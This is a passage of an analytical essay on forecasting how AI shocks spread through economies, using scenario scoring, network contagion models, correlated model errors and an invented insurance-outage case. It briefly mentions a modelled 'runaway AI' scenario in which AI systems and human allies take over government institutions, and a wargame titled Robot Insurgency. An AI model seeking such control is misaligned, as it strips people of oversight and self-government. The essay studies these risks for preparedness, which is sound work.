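| Many suppliers | −2 | +2 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Tested backups | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | – | – |
| No backups | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |

The scores represent claims about how the sector works. For example, firms that share a model have more to lose from an outage, so they have a reason to pay for backups (+1). But if there are few suppliers, firms will find it hard to get a backup (−2).

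To test a scenario, participants add up the influences on each possible state. In symbols, the total for state l of factor j is

θ(j, l) = Σ C(i → j),

where the sum runs over all the other factors i, and C is the score that factor i's current state gives to state l. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total, or ties for it.

A scenario with a shared model, few suppliers and tested backups is inconsistent. The total for tested backups is 1 − 2 = −1 and the total for no backups is −1 + 2 = +1, so these influences would lead firms to drop their backups. The same scenario with no backups is consistent, because the totals for a shared model (+1), few suppliers (+3) and no backups (+1) are higher than those for their alternatives (−1, −3 and −1). Only one other combination of the eight is consistent, the one in which firms spread their work across many suppliers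 and have tested backups.

The method shows participants what their judgements imply when taken together, but a consistent scenario is only as good as the scores used to build it. Scoring also takes a lot of work, since participants have to agree on 1,890 scores for 15 factors with three states each.

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a single language model to play five experts in a study of Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts argued over each item, then had to agree on a score and on how confident they were in it. Ross and Ross argue that human panels are small, often defer to dominant members and rarely record dissent. These are real problems, and the simulated panel's transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, let readers trace every decision. But five experts played by one model share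 the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who reached their views separately. The scores are more useful as a first draft for human experts to correct, which the study's design allows.

### Introducing the shock

The Office's guidance describes three types of shock: a policy expected to work fails, a trend expected to continue stops, or an unexpected event happens. Shocks can also be good news, and the Office's example of an unexpected event is worldwide support for safety standards. Users then ask how the shock would change conditions in their sector, which contingency measures would help, and whether it would make some of the scenarios more or less likely. Because the Office doesn't give likelihoods for its scenarios, users can say only whether a scenario has become more or less likely, not by how much.

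Cross-impact balance allows a more exact treatment of shocks. Ross and Ross use two kinds. A structural shock changes the influence scores. Suppose a good free model appears that firms can run on their own computers. Having few suppliers then no longer prevents firms from having backups, so the scores of −2 and +2 in that row both become 0. The total for tested backups rises to +1, and the total for no backups falls to −1. Firms that share a model now keep tested backups, and this new combination lasts because it is consistent.

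A dynamic shock leaves the scores alone and temporarily adds to the total for one state. After the ten-day outage, for instance, alarmed boards might add 3 points to the total for tested backups. This raises it from −1 to +2, above the +1 for no backups, and firms buy backups. The push then fades according to

η(t) = ρ × η(t − 1) + u(t),

where η is the size of the push, ρ is the share that carries over from one period to the next, and u is a new random disturbance. If ρ is 0.5 and nothing else happens, the push falls to 1.5 in the next period. The total for tested backups drops to +0.5, and firms let the backups lapse. The same outage could therefore have either a lasting or a passing effect, depending on whether it changes how the sector works or only gets people's attention for a while.

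Ross and Ross draw their structural shocks at random, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If normally distributed changes of that size affected every score in the example, the future with a shared model, few suppliers and no backups would become inconsistent only about once in 1,200 draws. Their distribution produces large changes more often, but shocks on this scale mainly test whether a scenario survives modest errors in the experts' scores. A free model that changes a score by two points is a much larger shock. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their framework does not explicitly model a break from one regime to another.

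*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, which reuses the simulated experts' scores, comes closer to a shock in the ordinary sense. One type of run has a much stronger disturbance in a single period, 2030. Other runs replace the whole table of influences with one for a more adverse world, or repeatedly redraw uncertain scores. When the author redrew the scores, 14 of 500 runs (2.8%) ended in high emissions. He counts an outcome as unexpected if it occurs in fewer than 15% of runs, and warns that these shares are not real-world probabilities. Neither paper is peer-reviewed.

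The author also says that his method doesn't cover missing factors. For example, neither the method nor a data series can reveal a shared data centre that nobody has thought to include.

### Putting numbers on catastrophes

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio, and financial markets by 2075* (Undheim and Ahmad, 2024) combines narratives with trend extrapolation. It starts from five stories: runaway AI, synthetic organisms that escape from laboratories, a climate catastrophe, a world war, and a technological boom that ends in collapse. Undheim and Ahmad had hoped to track 64 indicators but found too little data, so they used 19, including economic growth and trade. They had 10 to 50 years of historical data for each indicator, sometimes more, and extended it by about 50 years.

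Each shock changes an economy's annual growth rate, by 50% if it is "high", 30% if it is "medium" and up to 10% if it is "low". For example, a high negative shock would cut growth from 3% a year to 1.5%, leaving the economy 45% larger after 25 years instead of 109% larger. In most of the single-catastrophe cases, a negative shock slows growth without reversing it. The world war is an exception, with an 80% loss of GDP in 2070.

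They based the timing of recovery on the Great Depression, assuming that effects last about a decade, with the worst in the first five to seven years. They found that the world would recover within 25 years of even a deeply catastrophic single event, although in the world war scenario GDP barely regains its 2025 level. This finding largely restates the assumption, and the Depression is weak evidence about recovery from a nuclear war or runaway AI because it left factories, farms and governments standing. GDP is also a poor measure of some of these harms. In the runaway AI scenario, it rises steeply while AI systems and their human allies take over the institutions of government.

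The results change when catastrophes come close together, especially around the middle of the period. Undheim and Ahmad modelled three combinations of catastrophes and a "monster" scenario in which everything goes wrong. In all four, they made growth negative and allowed little rebound. In the monster scenario, they also multiplied the damage by 1.1 to 1.3 to represent interaction between the catastrophes. Under these assumptions, the economy does not recover by 2075.

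The interaction effect is an assumption of the model, not a result. Suppose two catastrophes would each destroy 20% of output. Without any interaction, together they would leave 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, a loss of 36%. A multiplier of 1.3 raises the loss to about 47%, and the extra 11 points come entirely from the modellers' choice of multiplier.

The number of catastrophes needed to put humanity on a path towards extinction, which is the study's main question, depends on how strongly the catastrophes are assumed to interact. When two simultaneous events simply doubled the damage, severe effects needed five to seven catastrophes. The abstract says three to five are enough with a modest interaction, while the conclusion says two or more. The researchers acknowledge that they modelled only economic effects, not deaths, and that even the monster scenario does not reach extinction. The study is most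 useful for showing how much the result depends on the strength of the interaction, which nobody has measured for events like these.

*Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023), a companion survey of 145 experts, found that they did not consider 2075 a relevant time frame for human extinction but were already strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. They agreed that the factors behind the scenarios mattered, and worried most about technology, particularly the combination of AI and biotechnology. The survey does not settle how much worse two risks are together, since experts can agree that the combination is worse without knowing whether the right multiplier is 1.1 or 3.

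### Tracing the responses

People's responses to a shock can be harder to predict than its direct effects, so some teams ask participants to act out those responses. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the heads of the main departments and agencies discuss security policy. They learn of an AI-related crisis and have to recommend what the government should do. RAND also designs each crisis as a signpost, an event that suggests which future is arriving.

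RAND runs the same scenario with several groups. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten, with 119 participants who included senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In that scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic. Repeating an exercise helps to separate responses that almost any group would have to make in that situation from those that depend on who takes part.

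Some responses depend heavily on what participants already believe. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that recommendations varied with how much time participants thought they had, which depended on how they defined artificial general intelligence. Those who thought the first country to develop it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. A scenario writer working alone would probably have picked one of these responses and missed the disagreement.

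Girven, who works on the series at RAND, says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction, and that each run adds a record of what people discussed, what they decided and where they hesitated. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of such simulations, and other groups run similar ones. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Even many runs can't show how likely a crisis is, because the organisers decide that it happens. If eight groups out of ten chose to shut down a model, that would be evidence about how such people decide under those conditions, though no lives or careers are at stake in a game.

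### Who is missing

These exercises mostly involve officials, researchers and AI specialists, and far fewer people who would bear the consequences of a shock or keep the affected systems running. RAND's committee has no seat for a hospital manager or a cloud engineer. The Office's list of outside experts for 2026 includes no one from a bank, an insurer or a trade union. CFG acknowledges that its group may have underrepresented some perspectives, and that the time required kept some experts from taking part.

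The Department of Health and Social Care consulted more widely when it adapted the Office's scenarios. It assumed very capable AI, chose the three scenarios with the fastest progress and extended them further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, among others, to check whether the results were credible and complete. Its list of interviewees does not include patients, although patient experience was one of its topics of analysis.

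For the outage, these gaps could hide much of the damage. An insurer knows how many claims it has failed to settle, but the team would need to ask the owner of a repair garage how many days she can pay her staff without the money. Ross and Ross use simulated stakeholders in place of some missing participants, including one for industry and one for civil society. This may remind a team of interests it had overlooked, but simulating a garage owner does not reveal how much money a real garage has in the bank.

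### Writing the narrative

The narrative has to turn all this material into a sequence of events. CFG drafted its scenarios year by year, and gave several of them the same opening until a distinctive event split them. A ten-day outage needs a finer timescale. It might begin like this:

*On the first morning, insurers assume that the fault will last an hour and tell customers to wait. By the evening, two of them try to switch to their backup and find that it runs in the same data centre. On day three, staff start sorting claims by hand, beginning with the largest, so small garages wait longest. On day five, the regulator has to decide whether insurers may pay claims without the usual fraud checks.*

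Each step specifies who acts and what they know at the time, so it can be checked. An engineer can judge whether the two models could share a data centre, and a claims manager can judge whether staff would really start with the largest claims. The regulator's decision is a natural place to split the story. In one version, insurers pay quickly and lose money to fraud, and in another, they wait and some garages close.

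Consistent states do not guarantee a convincing story, as Ross and Ross point out, so the draft needs readers who will challenge it. CFG first assumed that a US-China arms race would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the two countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, and CFG wrote both endings.

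## Why do connectivity and concentration enlarge a shock?

In the outage story, a fault at one developer stops claims handling at several insurers at once. Garages that have never used the model then close because claims go unpaid. Concentration explains why so many insurers stop together, and connectivity explains how the damage reaches the garages. Simple mathematical models of both show which quantities forecasters would have to find, whether from a data series or in a workshop.

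### Large shares

The ups and downs of individual firms should mostly cancel out across a whole economy. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, explains why they don't. If shocks to different firms are independent and all firms are equally volatile, the volatility of total output (the standard deviation of its yearly growth) is

σ_total = σ × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²),

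where σ is the volatility of each firm and s₁ to s_N are the firms' shares of output. The shares are squared because variances of independent quantities add up, and a firm with share s adds s²σ² to the variance of the total.

Suppose each firm has a volatility of 10%. With 100 equal firms, the squared shares sum to 0.01, whose square root is 0.1, so total volatility is 1%. If one firm has half the market and fifty others have 1% each, the sum is 0.255 and total volatility is about 5%. The large firm then accounts for 98% of the variance.

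Gabaix puts a typical large US firm's volatility at 12% a year. If the economy consisted of a million equal firms, its volatility would be only 0.012%, far below the observed fluctuations of around 1%. But firm sizes are very unequal, and the same calculation with actual 2008 sales gives 0.63%, about what 360 equal firms would produce. Shocks to the 100 largest firms appear to explain roughly a third of the variation in US output growth.

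The formula assumes that large firms are as volatile as small ones. Gabaix finds this approximately true, but a large AI supplier might be more reliable than its small rivals because it can afford more engineers and spare equipment. In the example, total volatility would return to 1% only if the firm with half the market were about one-seventh as volatile as the others.

Concentration by itself makes outages rarer but larger, and leaves the average amount of work lost unchanged. Suppose every AI supplier has a 1% chance each year of a ten-day outage. A sector that spreads its work evenly over ten independent suppliers loses a tenth of its AI work about once a decade, while a sector that relies on one supplier loses all of it about once a century. The total outage probably does more than ten times as much harm, since staff can do a tenth of the work by hand but not all of it.

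A short record can therefore make a concentrated sector look safer. Over 20 years, the sector with one supplier has an 82% chance of having no outage, compared with 13% for the sector with ten.

### Chains of failure

Now suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the initial failure, is

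1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

An R of 0.8 gives an expected total of 5, and an R of 0.9 gives 10. At an R of 1, the expected total is infinite, although a real sector would run out of firms. Near that point, a small error in R changes the total a lot. An analyst who puts R at 0.9, give or take 0.05, can only place the expected total between 7 and 20.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treat R as the product of the average number of links per member of a network and the chance that a failure passes along each link. If each firm has eight links and a failure passes along each with a 10% chance, R is 0.8. One more link per firm raises R to 0.9 and doubles the expected total number of failures. Both researchers work at the Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

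When R is above 1, a failure either dies out quickly or spreads through a large part of the network. In a large random network, the share it reaches, S, is the positive solution of

S = 1 − e^(−RS).

S is about 18% of the network at an R of 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. It is also the chance that a failure starting at a random point spreads that far. At an R of 1.5, about four in ten failures stop before spreading that far, so a few harmless incidents are weak evidence that a system is safe.

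Dividing the network into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts at a single point to about 15% of the network. An attacker who could start outbreaks in all four groups would still reach 58%.

### Links that absorb losses

In the branching model, every link can spread failure, but links can also share out a loss. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) studies banks that lend to each other and must pay outsiders, such as depositors, before they repay other banks. If one bank can't pay its debts, its creditors may fail too.

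In a simplified example, one bank has failed, and each of ten others can lose 25 before it fails too. The table shows how many of the ten fail under different patterns of lending.

| Pattern of lending | Initial loss of 190 | Initial loss of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| A ring, in which each bank owes money to one other | 7 | 10 |
| Every bank owes money to all the others | 0 | 10 |
| Two separate groups, with five of the ten exposed | 5 | 5 |

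When all ten banks are linked, they all survive a loss of 190, which costs each of them 19, but all fail after a loss of 300, which costs each of them 30. The threshold is 250, the most that the ten can absorb together. Splitting the banks into separate groups is worse when the loss is 190 but saves five banks when it is 300. Saving those five shifts more of the loss to depositors and other outsiders, who bear whatever the banks can't absorb. When the loss is 300, outsiders lose 175 if the banks are in separate groups and 50 if all ten share it.

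Acemoglu and colleagues find that for shocks below a threshold, the fully linked network is the least prone to contagion and the ring is the most prone. For larger shocks, dense links spread failures, and networks whose parts have few claims on each other are much safer. *Contagion in financial networks*, a Bank of England working paper by Gai and Kapadia (2010), calls such systems "robust-yet-fragile" because contagion may be unlikely but can be extremely widespread when it happens. The paper also suggests why the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to how it would cope later.

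Connectivity therefore amplifies a shock only under certain conditions, such as when the loss exceeds what the linked firms can absorb between them, or when sharing does not dilute the harm. If an insurer's unpaid bills fall on ten garages instead of one, each garage loses less. But a corrupted software update does the same damage to each computer however many it reaches.

In related work on production, Acemoglu and colleagues find that when effects pass between firms or sectors in simple proportion, the density of links makes no difference to the volatility of total output. The volatility depends instead on how unevenly the links are distributed, which is a matter of concentration. To predict how a system will respond to a shock, an analyst needs to know what passes along the links and how much loss each firm can bear, as well as how many links there are.

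### Failing together without a link

Firms can also fail together when no failure spreads from one to another. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes two ways this could happen with AI. Many organisations may depend on a single model that fails, or they may use different models that fail in the same way because their developers trained them on similar data.

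Gabaix's formula leaves this out because it assumes independent shocks. If N equal firms have shocks with a correlation of ρ between each pair, total volatility is

σ_total = σ × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ).

With 100 firms, each with a volatility of 10%, and a correlation of 0.25 between them, total volatility is again about 5%. This modest correlation raises total volatility as much as one firm with half the market would, yet a table of the firms' market shares would show no concentration. Adding firms hardly helps, since total volatility would still be 5% with a million of them.

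Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows why firms might choose the same system even when this leaves them worse off as a group. In their model, two employers take turns hiring from the same applicants, and each can use a shared ranking algorithm or its own independent judgement. The algorithm may be more accurate than either employer, which gives both a reason to use it. But if both do, they can make worse hires overall even without a shock, because the second employer no longer adds an independent judgement.

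Using several models may reduce the correlation less than firms expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

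This is good evidence that different models share some weaknesses, but it doesn't give us the value of ρ for the formula. Some exam questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, and some have mistakes in the answer key, so models could agree for reasons that have little to do with screening payments. We also can't tell from similar errors whether two models would go offline together, which depends on things like whether they run in the same data centre.

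Nagaraj and Lee analyse what a shared fault does to the worst outcomes for a population of AI agents. They use expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. Suppose a shared fault strikes with probability p and costs each agent M, on top of routine independent losses that average μ. As the population grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

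M × p/(1 − τ) + μ,

where 1 − τ is the share of cases counted as the worst, and p is no larger than that share. If M is 100, p is 1% and μ is 1, the expected loss per agent is 2. In the worst 5% of cases, however, the average loss is 21, however many agents there are. If each agent instead had its own independent 1% chance of losing 100, the average loss in a very large population would stay close to 2 even in the worst cases.

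The result follows almost directly from the assumption that one fault reaches every agent, so it does not show how likely such a fault is. Nagaraj and Lee say that their numbers are illustrative and that estimating real ones is the main open problem. They conclude that regulators need to limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk. This argument is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, such as some payments. For an outage, a tested backup and a fast repair would still prevent much of the harm.

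Agents may also respond to one another, for instance by reading each other's output. If each agent's harm rises by a fraction λ of its peers' average, the average harm is 1/(1 − λ) times what it would be without interaction. This has the same form as the branching total. If λ stays constant, however, the interaction doesn't create a shared risk in a large population, because independent variations in the agents' losses still cancel out around the higher average.

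The danger is greater if agents defer to each other more under stress. If stress raises λ from 0.2 to 0.8, average harm goes from 1.25 to 5 times its level without interaction, and it rises for the whole population at once. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this can happen even if every agent runs a different model. In their analysis, separating the agents into groups that come under stress independently reduces the risk.

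### When substitutes run out

Firms can often replace a supplier that fails, but only if the remaining suppliers have spare capacity. Suppose one AI supplier handles half of a sector's work, five others handle a tenth each, and every supplier could take on 20% more than it does now. If a small supplier fails, the others have more than enough spare capacity to take over. If the large one fails, the five small ones can take on only a fifth of its work, and 40% of the sector's work stops. Here concentration makes the initial loss larger and leaves less spare capacity to cover it.

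In *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026) used 2015 tax records to reconstruct Ecuador's national supply network, with 86,385 firms and about 3.4 million links between buyers and suppliers. In their model, a failed firm's customers lose inputs, its suppliers lose sales, and both can pass the disruption on. A small supplier is easy to replace at first but becomes harder to replace as other firms in its industry lose production.

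They compare the damage when several firms fail together with the sum of the damage when each fails alone. In the part of the network built around seafood, the failure of the largest cargo-handling firm, which has 33% of its industry, cuts the subnetwork's output by 6.5%. The failure of the fifth-largest, which has 5%, cuts it by 0.2%. If both fail, output falls by 35%, more than five times the sum. But if the two largest fail together, output falls by only 6.7%, so market share alone would not have identified the more dangerous pair.

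In the national network, the researchers found 39 sets of two to four firms whose joint failure cut modelled output by more than 90%. In the most extreme case, the separate failures of two firms would cut output by a total of 0.36%, but their joint failure cut it by 94%. One of the two probably didn't look important, because the pair illustrates a pattern in which a small firm supplies an essential input to a critical customer and a large firm in the same industry would normally be the substitute.

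Such sets are very rare. In a random sample of two million pairs, only 0.14% together did more than four times the expected damage, and most of those had little effect on the economy. Across all pairs, the interaction raised average damage by 0.71%. To find the dangerous sets, the researchers instead made groups of 100 or 500 firms fail at once, kept the groups that did at least three times the expected damage, and removed firms one at a time to see which ones mattered.

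The 90% figure is a model result, not a forecast for Ecuador. Fialkowski and colleagues call their results an upper bound if cascades unfold slowly, because the model leaves out stocks of goods and firms' efforts to find new suppliers over time. The model also omits price changes, and the data do not cover international trade, although imports could replace some missing goods. In the model, 64 firms can each cut national output by more than 80% by failing alone, which is hard to believe even of one firm and suggests that the model exaggerates. The finding that joint failures can be much worse than separate ones is more credible, since it requires only that firms can run out of substitutes.

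The firms in a dangerous set need not trade with each other or even belong to the same industry. In 17 of the 32 most destructive pairs, the two firms were in different industries, and most of the damage came from disrupting a third industry that both affected. In the outage case, an insurer might cope without its AI model by paying small claims unchecked, and without its payment processor by delaying transfers for a few days. It would then pass a separate test of each failure, but it could still fail if both happened together, because paying claims unchecked only helps the garages if the money can reach them.

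## Which method finds the amplifiers of an AI shock?

Trend data and workshops each supply part of what an analyst needs to find the amplifiers of a shock. The example of the ten-day outage, which uses invented figures, shows what each one supplies.

### The outage worked both ways

An analyst who relies on trends starts with the share of firms that rent the model, which was 20% in 2024, 33% in 2025 and 50% in 2026. A share can't exceed 100%, so she converts each one to odds (the share divided by the remainder). The odds are about 0.25, 0.5 and 1, doubling every year. Two more doublings bring them to 4 in 2028, a share of 80%. A straight line through the shares themselves would give almost the same answer for 2028 but would pass 100% in 2030.

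She then estimates the loss. The sector settles 100,000 claims a day, so a million fall due in ten days, and firms that rent the model handle 800,000 of them. In a regulator's survey, 40% of these firms report having a backup. The other 60% handle 480,000 claims, and their staff can settle a quarter of those by hand. That leaves 360,000 claims unsettled after ten days.

A workshop now considers the same outage. It includes insurers' engineers, claims managers, staff from the company that hosts the model, and garage owners. An engineer recalls that her firm's backup runs in the same data centre as the main model. The other firms check their contracts and find that half of all the backups run there. So only 20% of the firms have a backup that would work, and the estimate rises to 480,000 unsettled claims. A claims manager then points out that after bad storms insurers pay small claims without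 the usual checks. Half of the claims are small, so the estimate drops to 240,000.

A garage owner says her bank lends to her against claims that an insurer has approved, so if approvals stop, she loses her overdraft as well as her income. This arrangement does not appear in any of the insurers' records. Fewer claims would be stuck than the analyst first thought, but each could do more harm.

| Feature | What trend data reveal | What the workshop reveals |
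|---|---|---|
| Shares | How many firms rent the model, and a projection to 2028 | Impressions, which may be wrong |
| Substitutes | How many firms report a backup | Whether anyone has ever switched to it |
| Hidden dependencies | Only those that somebody already records | The shared data centre, and overdrafts that depend on approvals |
| Responses | What people did in earlier, shorter outages | What people expect to do, such as paying small claims unchecked |
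| Size of loss | A first estimate of 360,000 unsettled claims | Reasons to raise or lower that estimate |

The workshop found the shared data centre, but the firms had to check their contracts to learn that half of the backups were there. If they had relied on the engineer's story alone, they might have assumed that all the backups would fail and put the estimate at 600,000.

### What counting can do

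Concentration suits trend data because it is a ratio of things people already record, such as sales, chips or users. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), compiled data on about 500 large computing systems used for AI. Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% by 2025. Roughly three-quarters of that computing power was in the United States.

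Analysts can also track substitutes such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their lag behind the best closed models gives an idea of how good a replacement would be. Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in late 2025, although the two estimates used different measures. If the lag is that short, an insurer whose supplier closed for good could eventually move to a model nearly as capable. But the lag doesn't show whether the insurer has the chips and staff to do so within ten days.

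Trade figures show how much other countries depend on AI spending. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) reports that trade in AI goods grew by 29% between 2023 and 2025. All trade grew by 8.3%, and would have grown by only 4.6% without AI goods. These figures imply that AI goods made up around 13–15% of world trade but about half of its growth. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment. A cut in spending in either country would therefore affect exporters in many others. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* lists South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand among the suppliers whose growth forecasts have benefited. In Newsbeast's *ΔΝΤ*, a Greek news report, the IMF's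 chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, warns that AI supply chains depend heavily on a few countries and sectors, which could create bottlenecks.

Quantitative estimates also correct mistakes about scale that more discussion may not. People who have lived through a bad outage may believe that every firm uses the model that failed, which in the example would raise the analyst's first estimate from 360,000 claims to 450,000. Participants may also spend an hour on a link that carries hardly any money.

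### What the series leave out

A data series includes only what someone chose to measure. The supercomputer dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and its coverage may be worst for owners who keep their systems secret.

Growth can also become more concentrated for reasons that have little to do with AI. In the IMF's October 2026 figures, 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. AI spending contributed to the fall by favouring the countries that build AI systems or supply the hardware. But over the same months, the war in the Middle East pushed several Gulf economies into recession and hurt countries that import energy. Treating the whole fall as a measure of dependence on AI would overstate that dependence.

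Separate trends also omit interactions. Suppose the AI model and the sector's payment processor are each down on 1% of days. If their outages are independent, both are down together on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If half of each system's outages come from a shared data centre, both are down together on about one day in 200, or nearly two days a year. Each system's outage record looks the same in both cases. The analyst could compare the two records for overlaps, but she would find none if the systems began sharing the data centre only last month.

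A defender of trend data can reply that forecasters should count more things, which is a good answer for dependencies that somebody thought to record. For example, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. A regulator who combines the registers can find suppliers that hundreds of firms share, which a workshop of 20 people could not do. But the registers would not include a dependency like the garage owner's overdraft.

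People's responses are harder to capture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises two accounts of gradual AI catastrophe for extrapolating technical and economic trends while taking people's current attitudes for granted. In both, feedback always increases the danger, and society moves towards disaster with little opposition. Jedlička argues that people's responses can increase or reduce the danger. Customers who believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money, but people who fear AI may organise against it and slow it down. His historical examples make such responses plausible but don't show how strong they would be.

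The criticism also applies to workshops, because the accounts he criticises are scenarios. Organisers who ask participants only for risks will hear about amplifiers and may miss whatever would dampen the shock. In the outage, the insurers' habit of paying small claims without checking them halved the number of claims left unsettled.

### What the people who run a system know

Somebody often knows about a dangerous dependency before it causes trouble. The engineer knew where the backup ran and the garage owner knew the terms of her overdraft, but neither had a reason to tell the regulator. Written procedures tend to leave out workarounds, especially those that staff are not supposed to use. A workshop lets these people combine what they know, which is the best argument for involving them.

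A workshop works only if the right people attend. If one person in 50 knows about a dependency, a workshop of 12 people chosen at random has a 22% chance of including someone who does, and a workshop of 119 has a 91% chance. If the organisers invite only officials and academics, the chance may be close to zero however large the group. People who know about a weakness may also keep quiet. For example, a hosting company has little to gain from telling its customers that their backups are in the wrong building.

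Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, show how researchers can reach more people. They recruited 156 people in EU countries, divided equally between news consumers, content creators and technology developers, and analysed responses from 119. Each participant wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, about how generative AI could harm the news environment. The story needed a time and place, characters with goals, a main character from the participant's own group, and events that led to harm. The researchers asked for stories that were creative, specific, believable and plausible, and paid a £2 bonus for the best 10%.

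It is hard to tell how much these participants discovered, because the researchers first briefed them on generative AI's capabilities, current trends, and the technology's problems with accuracy, attribution and bias. A story about a chatbot that credits a quotation to the wrong newspaper, for example, could have come from the participant's own experience or from the briefing. The briefing had a sensible purpose, since people who know little about a technology may write about one that could not exist. But to find out what participants added, the researchers would have had to withhold the briefing from some of them and compare all the stories with a list of known risks compiled beforehand.

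The study does support inviting people besides experts, because Kieslich and colleagues found that the three groups brought different perspectives. It was less suited to finding connections. The instructions encouraged participants to consider how different characters' actions were connected, but each participant wrote alone, so a journalist who knew that her newsroom relied on one model could not have learned from a developer that a dozen rival newsrooms relied on it too.

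### Connections in official scenarios

The UN put connections at the centre of the scenarios in its Global Risk Report. It used a survey to identify the ten risks with the most links to other risks, and built four scenarios from them. Each combines one crisis with one level of international cooperation:

| Scenario | Crisis | International response |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Natural hazards | No joint action |
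| Status Quo | Global disinformation attack | Uncoordinated |
| Progress | New pandemic | Improved |
| Breakthrough | Global cybersecurity incident | Strong |

The survey answers also determined which further risks each crisis would set off. The team then added triggers, unlikely events that could abruptly change the stories. Finally, it translated the stories into inputs for International Futures, a computer model of 188 countries, by assuming which variables would change and by how much.

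This method is good at collecting connections that respondents already recognise. It is less likely to find one they have all overlooked, because the cascades follow their answers. The triggers do give the team some room to go further. The links also join broad categories of risk, so a link between cyberattacks and disinformation may be real but would not lead anyone to look for two backups in one data centre.

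The pairing also makes causes hard to separate, as in the UK's Take-Off scenario. Of the four crises, the cybersecurity incident most resembles an AI shock, but it is paired with the strongest international response, so a reader can't tell how far it would spread if governments failed to cooperate.

In the current AI scenarios from the UK's Government Office for Science, the distribution axis covers concentration, but no axis covers connectivity between AI systems. The adoption axis comes closest because it includes how much autonomy people will give AI. But a million agents that work separately and a million that exchange messages could have the same adoption score and respond very differently to a shock.

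The distribution axis also puts the number of developers and the cost of access on one scale, though the two can change independently. The Office itself expects a few companies to dominate the most advanced models while slightly weaker ones become widely available. An insurer that rents one of the weaker models may have dozens of alternatives, but if most of its competitors use the same model as it does, an outage will still stop them all at once.

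Workshop participants may have thought of connectivity even though it isn't one of the axes, since any set of six uncertainties has to leave a lot out. The Office encourages departments to write more detailed stress-test narratives for their own sectors. Connectivity probably belongs in those narratives, because hospitals and banks connect their systems in different ways.

### The IMF's AI bust

The IMF has combined a story about an AI shock with measured exposures and an estimate of the loss. Its October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* includes a box on risks to the main forecast, with charts of how different scenarios would change GDP. In one scenario, AI proves less productive or less profitable than investors expected, and AI investment falls sharply.

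The damage then spreads as share prices drop and households and businesses, now poorer, spend less. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) quotes the IMF's warning that AI-linked assets now make up a large part of the share and credit markets, and that borrowing conditions could tighten. Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, adds that AI companies may struggle to service their debts and may never receive the revenue promised to them. Asian exporters lose orders and the dollar weakens, according to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. A sell-off of AI shares has already hit Asia, leaving South Korea's main index 5.5% lower on the day the IMF published its forecasts.

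Press accounts differ on the size of the loss. 凤凰网 reports that world growth would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower in 2028. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* puts world GDP 1.1% lower and US output 1.8% lower by 2028. Losing 1.3 points of growth in one year would normally leave GDP about 1.3% below the forecast, rather than 1.1%. Either loss would be serious, but Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, thought growth was unlikely to fall to levels associated with a global recession. The IMF stresses that the scenario is not a forecast, and it does not say which of its AI scenarios is most likely.

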